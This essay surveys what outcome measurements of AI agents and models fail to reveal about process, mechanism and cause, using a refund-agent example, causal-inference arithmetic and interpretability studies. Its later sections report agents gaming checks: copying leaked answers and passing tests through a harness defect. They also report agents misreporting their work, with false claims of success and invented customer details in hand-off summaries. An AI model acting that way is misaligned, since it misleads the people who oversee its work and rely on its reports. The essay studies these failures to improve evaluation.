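# What outcome measurements of AI systems can and cannot show about process, explanation, replay and cause

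## What an outcome shows and what four further claims add

An outcome measurement records what an AI system produced or achieved, such as its answer to an exam question, its score on a benchmark, or the contents of a database once it has finished working. Developers rely on these measurements to compare models and decide what to release. People also take a correct answer or a completed task as evidence that the system reasoned its way there, that a researcher has explained its behaviour, that someone can safely run its recorded actions again, or that one part of the system was responsible for the result.

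All four claims can be false even when the measurement is accurate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars to illustrate the general point. Companies testing in California reported their mileage and their disengagements, the moments when automated driving stopped and a human took over. The companies chose different vehicles, routes and testing strategies, so a lower disengagement count does not show that a car is safer. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) treats the step from finding to claim as a separate part of scientific rigour, because a team can apply statistical methods correctly and still draw inferences it never justifies.

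### One refund and four claims

The following customer-support task is adapted from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A customer wants a refund for an order. The system has to confirm the customer's identity, look up the order, read the refund policy, calculate the refund, pay it and close the ticket. In this example, the correct refund is $64.

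The system is an agent, a language model that acts in several steps by calling tools. The model writes a request, such as "pay $64 to this account", and ordinary software carries it out. The software around the model is the harness, which supplies the prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules. Anthropic points out that testing "an agent" means testing the model and the harness together. Each run leaves a trace, the stored record of messages, tool calls, arguments and results. The outcome is separate from the trace. If an agent ends its trace with a message that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

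Suppose the database shows a $64 payment and a closed ticket. The right amount went to the right customer on this ticket, in this run.

A claim about process also covers the steps, information and internal computation that led to the outcome. Here, the claim would be that the agent reached $64 by reading the order and applying the policy. But it might have guessed, or copied the number from a leftover test file that contained the expected amounts. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes two human negotiators who win the same discount for their clients, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Cognitive scientists call two systems weakly equivalent when their inputs and outputs match. Strong equivalence, in Zenon Pylyshyn's original sense, also requires the same algorithm running on the same basic operations (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026, *Process-Constituted Intelligence*).

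*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) describes scientific agents that could fix systems they could not explain. They often got the cause wrong even when their own traces contained the evidence to settle it. Good process can also end in a bad outcome. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) presents a grading method that scores process and outcome separately. Under this method, an agent that does its best and reports an obstacle outside its control can get 100% for process and still fail the task.

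A claim to have explained the behaviour is a claim about how the model works. A researcher might propose that a small group of the network's parts compares the purchase date with the refund deadline, and that this comparison leads the model to pay. The correct refund is consistent with that account, but also with many rival accounts.

A good outcome is no evidence for or against the safety of running the recorded actions again, perhaps as a ready-made procedure for the next ticket. Looking up an order twice does no harm because the lookup is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect, but calling the payment tool twice may pay the customer $128. A carefully kept trace does not settle whether a rerun is safe either. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, notes that a cryptographic hash can expose later tampering with a record but does not establish that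 the record is true, and that anchoring the record with an outside service does not establish that it is complete.

The last claim is that one component caused the outcome. The shop's engineers added a policy-search tool in March, and they credit it because refunds have been correct more often since. But if they also rewrote the prompt that month, the new prompt may have caused some or all of the improvement.

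### Ways of intervening

Claims about explanation and about component causes usually require an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one part of a system or its input to see what happens. An intervention can change the harness or the model itself.

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Activations change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which are set during training.

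Ablation means removing or disabling a component and measuring the change in outcome. A researcher might set the activations of one unit in a model to zero, or an engineer might switch off the memory or the policy-search tool in a harness. A drop in the success rate shows that the rest of the system, as it stood, did worse without the component.

Activation patching replaces a model's internal activity in one run with activity from another run. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims about language models, gives the example of a model that reads that Mary gave a book to John and has to say whom she gave a pencil to. The experimenter records the activity of one attention head (a unit that moves information between words) on the same text with the names swapped, substitutes it for the head's activity in the original run, and checks whether the output shifts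 from "John" towards "Mary".

### Three levels of causal question

What such experiments can establish depends on the kind of question. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and all three apply to the refund agent:

- Association: do runs in which the agent opens the policy page end in a correct refund more often than other runs? A pile of old traces is enough to answer this.
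- Intervention: if the engineers take the policy page away, does the share of correct refunds change? Somebody has to take it away and count.
- Counterfactual: in the run that paid this customer $64, would the amount have come out wrong without the policy page? The question concerns one run that has already happened, under a condition that did not hold.

Joshi and colleagues apply the same levels to a model's internals, using refusal as the example behaviour. Let h stand for the activations at some layer and y for whether the model refuses a request. The associational finding is that p(y | h) differs from p(y), so knowing the activations helps predict refusal. This shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but it does not show that the layer computes refusal.

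The interventional finding compares p(y | do(h := h′)) with p(y), where "do" means that the experimenter set the activations to h′ rather than observing them at that value. If the two differ, changing the activations there changes refusal under the tested conditions. The difference does not establish that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would persist under a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). The counterfactual question is which activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it wrongly complied with.

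Evidence from one level does not support a claim at the next level up. Joshi and colleagues audited 186 published claims, and readers could find this mismatch between evidence and claim in roughly half of them.

Their strictest demand concerns counterfactuals. Pearl's method for answering counterfactual questions has three steps: infer from the observed run the background factors that shaped it, make the change, and compute forward while holding those factors fixed. Patching makes the change, they argue, but lacks the causal model that the other steps need. This seems too strict for a single pass through a network. The input and the weights already fix the result, so rerunning the same prompt with one activation replaced gives a definite answer for that prompt and that replacement, though not for what the activation means. (They list it as an open question when patching and counterfactual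 reasoning coincide.) Counterfactual questions are much harder to answer for a whole agent run, because the model usually picks its words partly at random, web pages change, and other customers alter the database in the meantime.

### Confounding, estimand, identification

Old traces mislead most often through confounding, where a common cause makes two things correlate even though neither affects the other. For example, an agent may have steps to spare on simple tickets and use them to open the policy page, but simple tickets also tend to end well whether or not it opens the page. The page then looks helpful even if it does nothing. Inside a model, an earlier layer may represent some other concept that causes both the activations under study and the refusal. The usual remedy is a matched control, a comparison condition that is the same in every relevant way except the factor being tested.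 For the policy page, this means running the same tickets with the same model and prompt, both with and without the page.

A controlled experiment still needs an estimand, which is the exact quantity a study sets out to measure. It could be the difference in the share of correct refunds on these 200 tickets between this agent with the policy page and the same agent without it. The question "Does the policy page help?" is too vague to be an estimand.

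Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case in which a test measured something other than its estimand. A newer model scored higher than its predecessor on a test that involved querying a database. The newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a query returns, and these happened to avoid a defect in the test harness. When an Anthropic engineer fixed the harness, much of the gain disappeared. The difference in scores was real, and the new model had in a sense caused it, but the estimand was skill at the task, and the scores also reflected luck in avoiding the defect. This is an anecdote on a software vendor's blog, so it shows that the error happens but not how often.

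Even a well-chosen estimand may not be identifiable. An estimand is identified when the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one answer to the question asked. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Repeatedly looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will never reveal which is magnetised, but a magnet will do so at once. The refund agent poses the same problem if the leftover answer file was in the test environment during every run. Ten thousand correct refunds would not show how many the agent copied from the file, and more runs of the same kind would only narrow the error bars on its success rate.

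### An average effect and the cause of one result

Suppose the engineers run a proper experiment on the policy-search tool. Of 100 tickets, the agent gets 80 right with the tool and 60 right without it, an average effect of 20 percentage points. That average alone doesn't show whether the tool caused the correct refund of $64.

If the tool never causes a ticket to fail, the 60 tickets that succeeded without it are all among the 80 that succeeded with it, and the tool made the difference on the other 20. But the tool could also fix all 40 tickets that would have failed and cause 20 that would have succeeded to fail, which also gives 80 successes. So the tool made the difference in at least 20 and at most 40 of the 80 successes. The chance that a randomly chosen success depended on the tool is therefore between 25% and 50%, and these two averages cannot narrow the range.

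Rerunning the one ticket without the tool partly helps. Because agents vary from run to run, the reruns give a failure rate for that ticket, which comes close to answering the question about the original run but does not settle it.

### A solver or a copier

The leftover answer file allows an exact calculation. Suppose the agent does one of two things on every run. Either it solves the task, and is correct 90% of the time, or it copies the leaked answer, and is correct 95% of the time (now and then it misreads the file). Before any test the two are equally likely. Then the agent gives a correct answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is a solver becomes

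0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49.

The correct answer slightly lowers the probability that the system is solving rather than copying, because copying produces correct answers more reliably. Each further correct answer multiplies the odds of solving by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. After ten correct answers in a row, the odds are about 0.58 to 1, a probability of 37%.

If the file instead contains a wrong value, a solver that ignores it is still correct 90% of the time, while a copier is correct only when it makes a copying error, say 5% of the time. One correct answer then raises the odds of solving over copying by a factor of 0.90/0.05 = 18.

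| Observed result | Chance of it from a solver | Chance of it from a copier | Probability of solving afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% |
| One correct answer, true value in the file | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| Ten correct answers in a row, true value in the file | 35% | 60% | 37% |
| One correct answer, wrong value in the file | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| One wrong answer, wrong value in the file | 10% | 95% | 10% |

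The arithmetic assumes that the agent sticks to one method, that the runs are independent, and that seeing a wrong value does not disrupt an agent that is actually solving the problem. The last assumption is the weakest, which is one reason real audits of this kind need several comparison conditions. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) describes one such audit, which uses matched value substitution.

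A measurement can distinguish two processes only if they would produce different results on it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. For a claim about a mechanism, they define an information distance between the true mechanism and the nearest one that would make the claim false, calculated from the results each would produce. If the distance is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. If it is positive and the experimenter tolerates an error probability of α, the average number of trials needed is at least log(1/α) divided by the distance.

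If the system is a solver and the rival hypothesis is that it is a copier, the distance is about 0.021 per run when the file contains the true value and about 2.4 when it contains the wrong one. An error probability of 5% then requires at least about 145 runs in the first case and between one and two in the second. The 145 runs would work only because a solver fails twice as often as a copier, a difference that shows up over many runs. If both were correct exactly 90% of the time, a million runs would leave the probability that the system is a solver at 50%.

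### When the outcome is enough

None of this matters if the claim is only about task success under the tested conditions. To learn how often this model, in this harness, refunds the right amount on tickets like these, a shop needs a sound check of the database and a fair number of runs. It can ignore whether the model solved each task or copied the answer.

The phrase "under the tested conditions" matters, though. If the answer file will not exist once the agent serves real customers, a forecast of its success there depends on whether it solved the test tasks or copied the answers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say more generally that good test results carry over to deployment only if the right kind of mechanism produced them, and that the results cannot identify the mechanism. They still call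 tests of behaviour essential for quick iteration during development, first safety screening and deciding what to examine more closely. They reserve the more demanding study of internals for questions such as whether a model hides its intentions, whether it lacks a capability altogether, or whether a guarantee holds beyond the inputs tested.

Even when a claim is only about success, one successful attempt is little evidence of the success rate, and an agent with a respectable rate can still be inconsistent. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The definition of success also has to be right. On a flight-booking problem from a customer-service benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although its solution served the customer better. Fixing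 the success criterion doesn't require knowing how the model found the loophole.

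## Why the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms

The refund agent that copies from a leaked answer file is one case of a general problem. For any finite set of tests, a table of stored answers can give the same outputs as a system that works the answers out. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for agents with a memory.

Suppose an agent keeps a log of its past actions and the score each one earned, and uses the log to choose an action for each new task. For any finite set of test tasks, we can build a second agent that ignores the log and looks up the first agent's action for each task in a stored table. The two agents choose the same actions, so they get the same accuracy, average reward and any other statistic that depends only on those actions. Adding a task to the test only adds a row to the table. Some developers check whether an agent uses its memory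 by emptying the memory and comparing the results. The second agent can pass this check too if it switches to another table, which stores the actions the first agent chooses with an empty memory.

Xu and colleagues built such a pair from an agent that reads a log and a table that needed six entries for each log. The two agreed on all 13,824 test decisions. When the researchers relabelled the actions in the log so that each score belonged to a different action, the log-reading agent changed about two thirds of its decisions and the table changed none.

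The table works only because its builder knows the tests in advance. A table of a thousand products of four-digit numbers would fail almost every fresh multiplication question, since there are 81 million possible pairs. Passing fresh tests is good evidence against stored answers. But it does not distinguish between different ways of computing the right answer, and two methods that agree on one kind of question can disagree when conditions change.

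### Two memories that match until the records move

Ordinary training can also produce such a pair. Xu and colleagues trained two "memory writers", programs that turn a log into a stored state the agent uses to choose an action. Both had to learn to subtract 0.5 from each score and pick the action with the highest total. The additive writer keeps a running total for each action and learns to choose from the totals. The recurrent writer keeps 16 numbers and updates them as it reads each record.

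Every log had 32 records in four blocks of eight, one block for each action. The best action scored between 0.78 and 0.94, and the others scored between 0.06 and 0.22. The team trained five pairs of writers, each writer on its own logs, and then tested each pair on 96 new logs. The two writers in a pair always made the same choice, and they also matched when their memories were empty.

The team then reordered the records, keeping each action with its score. This left the totals unchanged, so the additive writer made the same choices as before. But the recurrent writers changed between 54% and 80% of their choices, depending on the pair.

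This result is less surprising given that the recurrent writers had only seen logs in tidy blocks, and neither the training goal nor the test rewarded ignoring the order of the records. The team also trained a recurrent writer on shuffled logs. It depended less on order but did not learn the task well enough to pass their quality check.

A more practical experiment compared four ways of storing a log when there is room for only 16 records. In development their average scores were almost equal, ranging from 0.674 to 0.677. The team then loaded the same events in a different order, as might happen when an engineer restores a backup. In all 64 cases, this changed what was kept by the first-in, first-out memory, which drops its oldest entries when it is full, but it never changed what the other three kept. On new tasks, the reordering changed more than half of the agent's decisions with the first-in,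 first-out memory, even after allowing for ordinary variation between runs. Yet the average score with that memory fell only from 0.673 to 0.668, so the change would have been hard to detect from the score alone.

### Predicting an agent in a changed environment

How much could an observer learn from behaviour with unlimited data? Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, answer this for an idealised agent, under assumptions that favour the observer:

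- The agent behaves as if it had a world model, a set of cause-and-effect rules that connect its decisions and circumstances to results.
- The agent is "grounded": its world model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment. In symbols, P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d. Here V stands for all the variables, P_d for their true distribution under decision d, and P̂_d for their distribution in the agent's world model.
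- The agent picks the decision with the highest expected result Y according to its world model. Y runs from 0 to 1, and the observer can see it.
- The observer knows P_d(V) for every decision d.

Now the environment changes so that some variable Z always has the value z. The observer can rule out a decision d\* if every world model that fits the data favours some other decision d. To state when this is possible in a context c (the other circumstances the agent can see), let q_d be the share of cases under decision d in which Z already had the value z. Let r_d be the share in which Z had that value and the context was c, and let m_d be the average result in those cases. The observer can rule out d\* if and only if, for some other decision d,

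m_d r_d / (r_d + 1 − q_d) − (m_d\* r_d\* + 1 − q_d\*) / (r_d\* + 1 − q_d\*) > 0.

When there is no context to consider, r equals q and the condition reduces to

m_d q_d − (m_d\* q_d\* + 1 − q_d\*) > 0.

The left side is the worst case for d minus the best case for d\*. The data show how each decision turns out when Z was already z. They don't show what would happen in the other cases if Z were z, so the worst case is that those all go badly under d and perfectly under d\*.

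Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Z records blood pressure and has the value 1 in 40% of patients. A hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that fixes Z at 1. Two world models, called A and B here, fit the original data exactly but favour opposite treatments for the new patients:

| Share of good results | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
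|---|---|---|
| Original patients, world models A and B | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, world model A | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, world model B | 80% | 40% |

An agent with either world model, A or B, chooses treatment 1 for the original patients. When blood pressure is fixed, an agent with model A still chooses treatment 1, but an agent with model B switches to treatment 0. In the data, 40% of patients had Z = 1 and did well on treatment 1, and 20% had Z = 1 and did well on treatment 0. The theorem's expression is therefore 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4 for ruling out treatment 0, and 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8 for ruling out treatment 1. Both values are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

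The condition is demanding. If Z has the value z in a share p of cases whichever decision the agent takes, d must beat d\* in those cases by more than (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.9, d needs an advantage of just over 11 percentage points. At p = 0.5 or below, no advantage is large enough, however much data the observer collects.

An observer can narrow the range of possible choices by watching the agent in several environments, especially ones in which experimenters have already fixed some of the variables that will change. Knowing part of the true causal structure also narrows the range. For example, the observer might know that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and the result once some third variable is taken into account. Data about the new environment help as well, because an observer who knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, cannot rule anything out.

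Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the agent's world model may differ slightly from reality (by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions), the two bounds in the medical example fall from −0.4 to −0.55 and from −0.8 to −0.88. They also fall if the agent's goal is only correlated with the result the observer measures. If the goal and the measured result have no known connection, both bounds drop to −1, the lowest possible value, and the observed behaviour no longer rules anything out.

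These are worst-case limits because they count every world model that fits the data, however contrived, so an observer who picks the simplest one may often be right. But that choice depends on an assumption about which world models are likely, and the observer cannot derive that assumption from the observed behaviour.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

When several mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, the natural next step is to look inside the system. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the algorithm a neural network runs by examining its internal parts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation meets the field's usual standards. They used networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation.

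The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, a logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation of the network has to name an algorithm, such as a particular combination of AND and OR gates, and show which part of the network implements each gate. Researchers search for explanations in two ways.

One way to explain a network's behaviour is to first find a circuit, a subset of the network's parts proposed as the mechanism of that behaviour. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate whose values fit the neuron's activity.

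The other way starts with the algorithm. The researcher proposes a combination of gates and searches the network for neurons that could correspond to each gate. To test a match, the researcher replaces a gate's value with the value it has on a different input, makes the corresponding change to the neurons by activation patching, and checks whether the algorithm and the network still agree. In a perfect match, they agree for every pair of inputs.

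Both searches found far too many explanations:

| | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| XOR example | 45,543 (85 circuits with about 536 readings each) | 159 (placements of two algorithms) |
| Median, two neurons per hidden layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median, five neurons per hidden layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The medians come from networks trained on a range of logic gates and leave out networks in which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. The circuit-first medians are underestimates because the team skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

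One circuit can be read in several ways. In another XOR network, one neuron's activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when only one is, and highest when neither is. To read the neuron as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a threshold between "off" and "on". With a low threshold, it is a NAND gate, which is off only when both inputs are 1. With a high threshold, it is a NOR gate, which is on only when both are 0. Nothing in the network determines which threshold is right, and the later neurons can be interpreted to fit either reading.

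The raw counts exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit in that network, but only six of these differ from one another in whether some neuron counts as on or off. The rest swap in gates that give the same output for every combination of inputs that can occur. That still leaves six explanations, and preferring the simplest circuit did not single one out in their experiments.

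Training a network on more tasks can reduce the number of working circuits. When the team trained one network on several logic gates at once, the count fell as they went from one gate to four and then levelled off. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers. If the earlier layers contain any working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. But those last layers are tiny, so this is weak evidence about large models, and the team acknowledges that its toy networks differ drastically from language models.

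### Groups of neurons in pretrained language models

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested a narrower version of the question on three pretrained language models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. The test questions needed two steps. For example, to say who killed the main character's father in *The Lion King*, a model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar.

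For each question that a model could answer, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with activity from the simpler question about who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, to the right one. Replacing the activity of 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. A few neurons were usually enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

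Such alternatives were more common when the model's margin, the amount by which its raw score for the right answer exceeded its score for the intermediate one, was small. Separate subsets worked in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a margin of 4 or more. In the other nine high-margin cases, any two subsets that changed the answer shared at least one neuron.

Part of this pattern probably arises because many small pushes are enough to change a model's answer when it barely prefers the right one. Yavuz also chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the results for one model, and searched only the 12 selected neurons. The high-margin cases therefore do not show that those models have a unique mechanism.

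*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) provides more direct evidence about whole circuits. It describes two subnetworks of a language model that both achieve perfect accuracy on a standard test of grammar and context, which involves completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Of all the parts that appear in either subnetwork, only 4.1% appear in both. Multiple working circuits therefore also occur outside toy networks, although one task does not show how common they are.

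Yavuz also found that a group's effect on the answer does not always show what the group contributes. In a smaller model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activity with their activity on questions about other cities also changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for all the questions, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried anything specific to one city.

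### When rival explanations agree

Having several explanations is harmless if they all give the same answer to the question that matters. Suppose two explanations of the refund agent both include a comparison of the purchase date with the deadline, but place it in different layers. Under either explanation, the agent will refuse a late request, so a shop that only wants to know about late requests can ignore the difference. But an engineer who wants to edit or monitor the comparison needs to know which layer it is in.

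The theorem of Bellot and colleagues shows that an observer who never finds out which world model the agent has can still rule out a dangerous decision, if the agent would reject it under every world model that remains possible. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar view, on which an explanation only needs to be useful for prediction or control. When they count explanations, they treat the same algorithm in two different places in the network as two incompatible explanations. That difference matters to someone editing the network but may not matter to anyone else.

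Two mechanisms are interchangeable for a given use only if their behaviour agrees under the conditions of that use. The additive and recurrent memory writers were interchangeable as long as the logs stayed in their usual blocks. A company that never reorders its logs could choose either, but one planning to merge two logs would first have to test both writers on shuffled records.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models share an explanation without first specifying the explanation. They call two interpretations equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can check every possible model, so they use an approximation. They make variants of each model by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then test whether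 a model's internal activity is more similar to that of its own variant or to that of the other model. If the two models share an interpretation, the variant should be more similar only about half the time, giving a score near 1. If the variant is nearly always more similar, the score is near 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on neural networks whose algorithms were known. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate, so accuracy was little help in identifying which algorithm a network used. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm got high scores, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. The method can therefore recognise partial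 similarity as well as a complete match.

They also applied it to two families of pretrained language models, GPT2 and Pythia, on the task of completing sentences about John and Mary. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This fits earlier research, which found one circuit in the GPT2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. On this task, a researcher could therefore study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one more than ten times its size. However, two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT2 models, and Sun and Toneva do not know why.

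The method still requires someone to find circuits, because a researcher making a variant has to know which parts of a model can change without affecting the behaviour. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this from circuits that others had published. If a model has several working circuits, as the small XOR networks do, a part that one circuit leaves out may be essential to another.

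## Checking the steps behind successful runs

Anyone who wants to know how an agent reached a result can start with its trace, which is much easier to read than the activity of its neurons. The trace can show, for example, whether the refund agent confirmed the customer's identity before it paid, but it does not identify the algorithm inside the model.

### Right result, broken rules

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined runs on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and changes a database. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each of the benchmark's airline and online-shop tasks. τ-bench scores a run mainly on its end result, for example whether the final database is right.

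The team added measures of cost, of how well the agent served the customer, and of whether it kept to the rules. For the parts that needed judgement, they gave GPT-5 the company's policy, the expected solution and the full transcript. Six of its yes-or-no checks decide whether a success still counts:

- Policy compliance (I_pc): the agent's actions followed the policy.
- Policy faithfulness (I_pf): the agent described the policy correctly.
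- Execution consistency (I_ec): the agent did what it claimed to have done.
- Data faithfulness (I_df): the prices, dates and other details it gave match the tool results.
- Intent adherence (I_intent): the agent respected the customer's stated wishes.
- Question fulfilment (I_qf): the agent answered every direct question or explained why it didn't.

Each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If U is 1 when τ-bench counts the run as a success and 0 otherwise, the stricter score is

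U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf.

A single zero makes the whole product zero. Cao and colleagues call a run with U = 1 and U′ = 0 a corrupt success.

In one GPT-5 run, a customer complained about a delayed flight, falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. To pass, the agent only had to look up her profile and leave the database unchanged. It did both, so U = 1. The profile listed her as a regular member, but when the agent passed the case to a human colleague, its summary described her as a Gold member, so I_df = 0 and therefore U′ = 0, regardless of the other five checks. A colleague who trusted the summary might have paid her the compensation reserved for Gold members.

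Violations like this were common in all three models' successes:

| Model and task set | Success rate on τ-bench | Success rate after the six checks | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

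The checks reverse the order of Kimi and Mistral on the shop tasks, while GPT-5 stays first on both sets. They also lower the consistency scores. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the shop tasks, but without a violation on only 24%. The other two models did so without a violation on at most 4%.

The formula gives every violation the same weight, so misquoting a baggage allowance counts as much as cancelling a booking that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The last column therefore shows how often something went wrong, and a company that cares about severity would need to weight the violations differently.

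Cao and colleagues define corrupt successes as successes achieved through violations, but their formula counts any successful run that contains a violation. The false Gold summary did not contribute to the success, because the agent had already looked up the profile and an accurate summary would also have left the database unchanged. To find out whether breaking a rule helps an agent succeed, someone would have to make the agent follow the rule and compare the success rates.

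Sometimes the benchmark itself was wrong. In another run, a customer with a family emergency asked to cancel a ticket, which the policy did not allow. The agent correctly refused and offered a new booking, which she accepted. But the customer simulator put its end-of-conversation marker in the same message, so the agent could not make the booking. The database stayed unchanged, and τ-bench counted the run as a success. If the agent had made the booking, which the policy allowed, τ-bench would have counted a failure. The researchers found this error by reading the run.

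GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models under test, so its verdicts needed checking. The researchers read all 131 airline runs that it had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. Removing the false alarms would lower GPT-5's own share of corrupt successes on the airline tasks only from 27% to 25%. The review covered only runs that the judge had flagged, so it could not show how many violations the judge missed, or whether it missed more of them in GPT-5's own runs.

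### False claims of success

An agent can also claim to have finished a task when it has not. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success. The refund agent could produce either problem:

| What the refund agent does | Database check | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms the customer's identity and pays $64 | Pass | Sound success |
| Pays $64 without confirming the customer's identity | Pass | Corrupt success |
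| Pays nothing and tells the customer that the refund is on its way | Fail | False success |
| Pays nothing and admits it | Fail | Honest failure |

A sound check of the database catches every false success without evidence about process, but it catches no corrupt successes. False success becomes a problem when nobody checks the database, so people rely on the agent's own report.

Advani analysed 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those (36% of failures and 6% of all runs) its closing message claimed success. The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani identified the claims by searching for phrases such as "has been processed". A manual check of 200 failures agreed with the labels in 91.5% of cases.

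The problem also appears where wording plays no part. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, agents write "success" or "fail" into a database field when they finish. Agents wrote "success" in 76% of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry. Advani left out two agent designs that always write "success", because their entries carry no information.

Advani had five language models read the runs and judge whether the agent had completed its task, then measured how well their answers separated false successes from genuine ones. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The best result was 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification did not improve on it.

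Advani blames confident closing messages, and the judges did tend to rate failed runs with such messages as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure. But removing the closing message raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, so confident language is at most part of the explanation.

A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs, trained on labelled runs, did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If a company reviewed the 10% of runs that the classifier ranked as most suspicious, it would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. About half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. The classifier also needs training examples from the setting where it will be used. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the other way round, the AUROC fell to about 0.67.

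These results can be consistent with the accuracy of the GPT-5 judge in the study by Cao and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Cao and colleagues asked about specific mismatches and checked how many of the judge's flags were right. Advani tested whether judges could pick out failures among successes. A judge can be right nearly every time it raises a flag and still miss most of the cases it should flag.

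### Correct answers with flawed working

In mathematics and engineering, the visible steps are usually a written derivation. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) had seven evaluators grade solutions to 455 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist problems. The evaluators were former national-level Olympiad medallists or people who held or were studying for a relevant doctorate.

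Some of the problems require a final answer as well as a proof. On these, DeepSeek R1 gave the right answer 63% of the time, but none of the solutions behind those answers was fully correct. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share, with fully correct solutions behind 14% of its right answers.

One problem of this type asks for all functions f with f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). Guessing f(x) = kx and checking that it works is easy. The hard part is proving that no other function works, and a model that stops at the guess still has the right answer.

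The grades show that the written proofs were inadequate. Mahdavi and colleagues also conclude that the models used heuristics and educated guesses, which is plausible, but grading a proof cannot establish it. The samples may also have been small, since one reported share, 12.5%, equals one solution in eight. All five models in the study are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

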